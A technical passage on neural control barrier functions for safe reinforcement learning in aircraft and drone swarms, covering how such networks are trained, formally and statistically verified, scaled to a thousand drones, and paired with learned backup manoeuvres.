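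A collision may already be unavoidable from a state that breaks no limit yet, so Zhang and colleagues label a sampled state safe only if the latest policy avoids collisions from it for a set number of steps, 32 in most of their tests. They label states in collision unsafe and leave the rest unlabelled. When they looked only four steps ahead, more vehicles collided.

A loss of zero shows that the condition holds at the samples, but not between them. In the running example, suppose a network reproduces the barrier h_I for the 45-degree turn exactly, except for a ripple one metre high that repeats every 10 m of distance. If the samples are 10 m apart and fall at the bottom of each ripple, the network has the correct value and slope at every sample, so the error does not affect the loss. Between samples, the slope is wrong by up to 0.31, which changes dh/dt by up to 63 m/s when the aircraft flies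 head-on at 200 m/s.

At h_I = 500 m, the condition lets h fall at no more than 50 m/s. The full backup turn would hold the true h_I constant, but the network's version falls at up to 63 m/s during the same turn. If the aircraft cannot turn more tightly, no permitted command satisfies the condition there. Denser sampling soon becomes impractical, for the same reason as the reachability grids described earlier.

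### Checking the network after training

A proof has to cover the states between the samples. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small regions and, for each region, calculate linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its gradient and the dynamics. These give bounds on dh/dt + γh for the best permitted command. If the lower bound is not negative, the condition holds throughout the region. If the upper bound is negative somewhere in the supposed safe set, the barrier is invalid. If neither is true, the algorithm splits the region in two and recalculates the bounds.

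On one benchmark, this took 1.7 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, compared with 635 seconds for a general solver called dReal. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time on it. The number of state variables matters more than the number of neurons. A cart balancing a pole has only four state variables, but checking its barrier involved about three million regions and took 36 minutes on a desktop computer with an older graphics card.

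dReal is a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. To check a barrier, the engineer has it search for a state that breaks the condition. If it proves that no such state exists, the barrier is valid for the model. Otherwise, it reports a possible violation, which may be only a numerical near miss. The engineer can add real violations to the training samples and train the network again. Control limits make the search slower. In *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025), they required additional variables and lengthened the verification.

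Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, reduce the search for networks made of straight-line pieces. Such a network is a simple linear function within each of many regions, and by Nagumo's condition only the regions that contain part of the boundary h = 0 matter. Their program finds one of these regions and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the whole boundary. It then looks for a point where the system would move outwards. The cost still rises steeply with the number of state variables:

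| State variables | Neurons in the two hidden layers | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 and 96 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 96 and 96 | 5.5 hours |
| 4 | 24 and 24 | 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 12 and 12 | 8.6 hours |

These systems had no control input, so each check applied to a controller that was already fixed. The aircraft models in earlier sections have control inputs and seven or eight state variables. In their review, Kushwaha and Biron name systems that have many variables, or that a controller can only partly observe, as the main obstacle to wider use of barrier functions in reinforcement learning.

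Another way to cover the gaps is to use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the checked quantity can change. If a sample satisfies the condition with 5 m/s to spare, and the spare amount changes by at most 0.5 m/s per metre, the condition holds everywhere within 10 m. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) uses such a bound between the checked points of a simulated backup manoeuvre. The margin is half the time between points, multiplied by the fastest possible change of state and the steepest slope of h. For a flat fence, an aircraft at 200 m/s and a check every 0.1 seconds, the margin is 10 m. Covering a whole state space this way takes much more computation, because halving the spacing in eight variables multiplies the number of samples by 256.

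Statistical checks avoid this growth. If 3,000 randomly chosen states all satisfy the condition, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails for at most 0.1 percent of states chosen the same way. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables, so this check is possible even for a detailed aircraft model.

However, the result is much weaker than forward invariance, which allows no exceptions. The failing 0.1 percent could all lie along one stretch of the boundary, and a policy that earned reward there would return repeatedly. Small risks also accumulate. If each update had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, a filter with 20 updates per second would have a 7 percent chance of failing at least once in an hour. Rabiee and Safari object to earlier statistical methods for this reason.

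### One barrier for a thousand drones

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, so a barrier trained for two aircraft does not work for three. Zhang and colleagues use a graph neural network, which applies the same calculation to every neighbour and combines the results. Each drone computes its own h from the neighbours and obstacles within its sensing radius. In their experiments, the network's weight on a neighbour fell to zero towards the edge of that radius, so h did not jump when a neighbour came into range.

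Zhang and colleagues prove that one barrier function can protect a group of any size if it satisfies the barrier condition for every arrangement of the drones. The trained network is only a candidate for such a function, and the condition also assumes that all the drones follow the trained policy. During training, the policy imitates a central quadratic program that uses the current learned barrier to make the smallest safe change to the nominal commands. In operation, each drone flies the trained policy without a filter.

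The researchers trained the networks with eight vehicles and eight obstacles, then simulated up to 1,024 vehicles. With 128 obstacles, more than 98 percent of vehicles reached their goals without a collision, both in groups of 256 and in groups of 1,024. At 98 percent, about 20 of 1,024 vehicles would still collide or fail to arrive. These vehicles had simple linear dynamics. The larger groups also had more space, so the crowding was about the same.

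Crowding caused more problems than the number of vehicles alone. When Zhang and colleagues increased the group from 8 to 1,024 in a fixed area without obstacles, a smaller share of vehicles reached their goals, probably because deadlocks became more common. A reinforcement learning method that penalised collisions kept its arrival rate near 100 percent, but its safety rate fell significantly. All the methods did worse with nonlinear dynamics, where GCBF+ had a success rate above 55 percent, compared with less than 10 percent for an earlier version that ignored control limits.

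In the comparison, the central filter with a hand-made barrier needed too much computation to handle more than 32 vehicles. A decentralised filter, also with a hand-made barrier, was about as safe as GCBF+ when the barrier gain was 0.1, but far fewer vehicles reached their destinations. With a gain of 1, it required more control than the vehicles could produce, and more of them collided.

Later work has extended the method without removing these weaknesses. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) adapts graph barriers to teams of different robots. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ as its controller but omits obstacles from its large-group tests because GCBF+ is known to deadlock around them.

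Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026) object in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* that learned distributed control lacks formal guarantees when the network of vehicles changes. Their safety layer instead predicts the group's motion with a model. Vehicles can join or leave, and if a change makes the group temporarily unsafe, the method guarantees recovery. They tested it on a platoon of miniature race cars.

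### Learning only the backup manoeuvre

Rabiee and Safari keep the proved structure of a backup barrier and learn only an additional backup controller, which is a neural network. The engineer supplies one or more ordinary backup controllers, each with its own backup set. A state counts as safe if the simulated path of at least one controller, learned or supplied, passes the usual test. When the network's path reaches a backup set, the engineer's controller for that set takes over.

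As long as the model is correct, the safety proof holds however poor the network is, so the vehicle can stay safe throughout training. An untrained network produces paths that fail the test, so it adds no states to the safe set and the original backup controllers still protect the vehicle. The network's reward is the safety margin along the simulated path. As the network improves, more of its paths pass and the safe set grows.

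Rabiee and Safari tested the method on a simulated pendulum with two state variables and limited torque. The two original backup controllers held it upright or at 90 degrees. The task rewarded an angle of about 46 degrees, which was outside the initial safe set. After 100 training episodes, the safe set had grown to include that angle, and the policy earned more reward than it did with the original backup controllers alone. Neither version broke a constraint during training, while an unfiltered policy broke constraints repeatedly.

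They also reduced the computation needed for the filter's gradients by working backwards along the simulated path. This takes 16 equations for an eight-state aircraft, compared with 72 for the full quadratic program described earlier. Cinun and Hu describe a 2026 method, PS2-RL, that trains the task policy together with a backup filter and can use either a learned or a hand-designed backup.

A network could also choose the filter's barrier gain, γ, during flight. The proof from the first section still works if γ varies smoothly and stays below a fixed limit, and if some permitted command always satisfies the condition. A poor choice of γ would then make the flight inefficient but not unsafe.

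In the running example, the 45-degree turn needs about 3,000 m more airspace than a 4 g turn, and a learned backup manoeuvre could recover most of that. But training rewards whatever works best in the model, so it could favour a turn that needs more lift than the real wing can supply.
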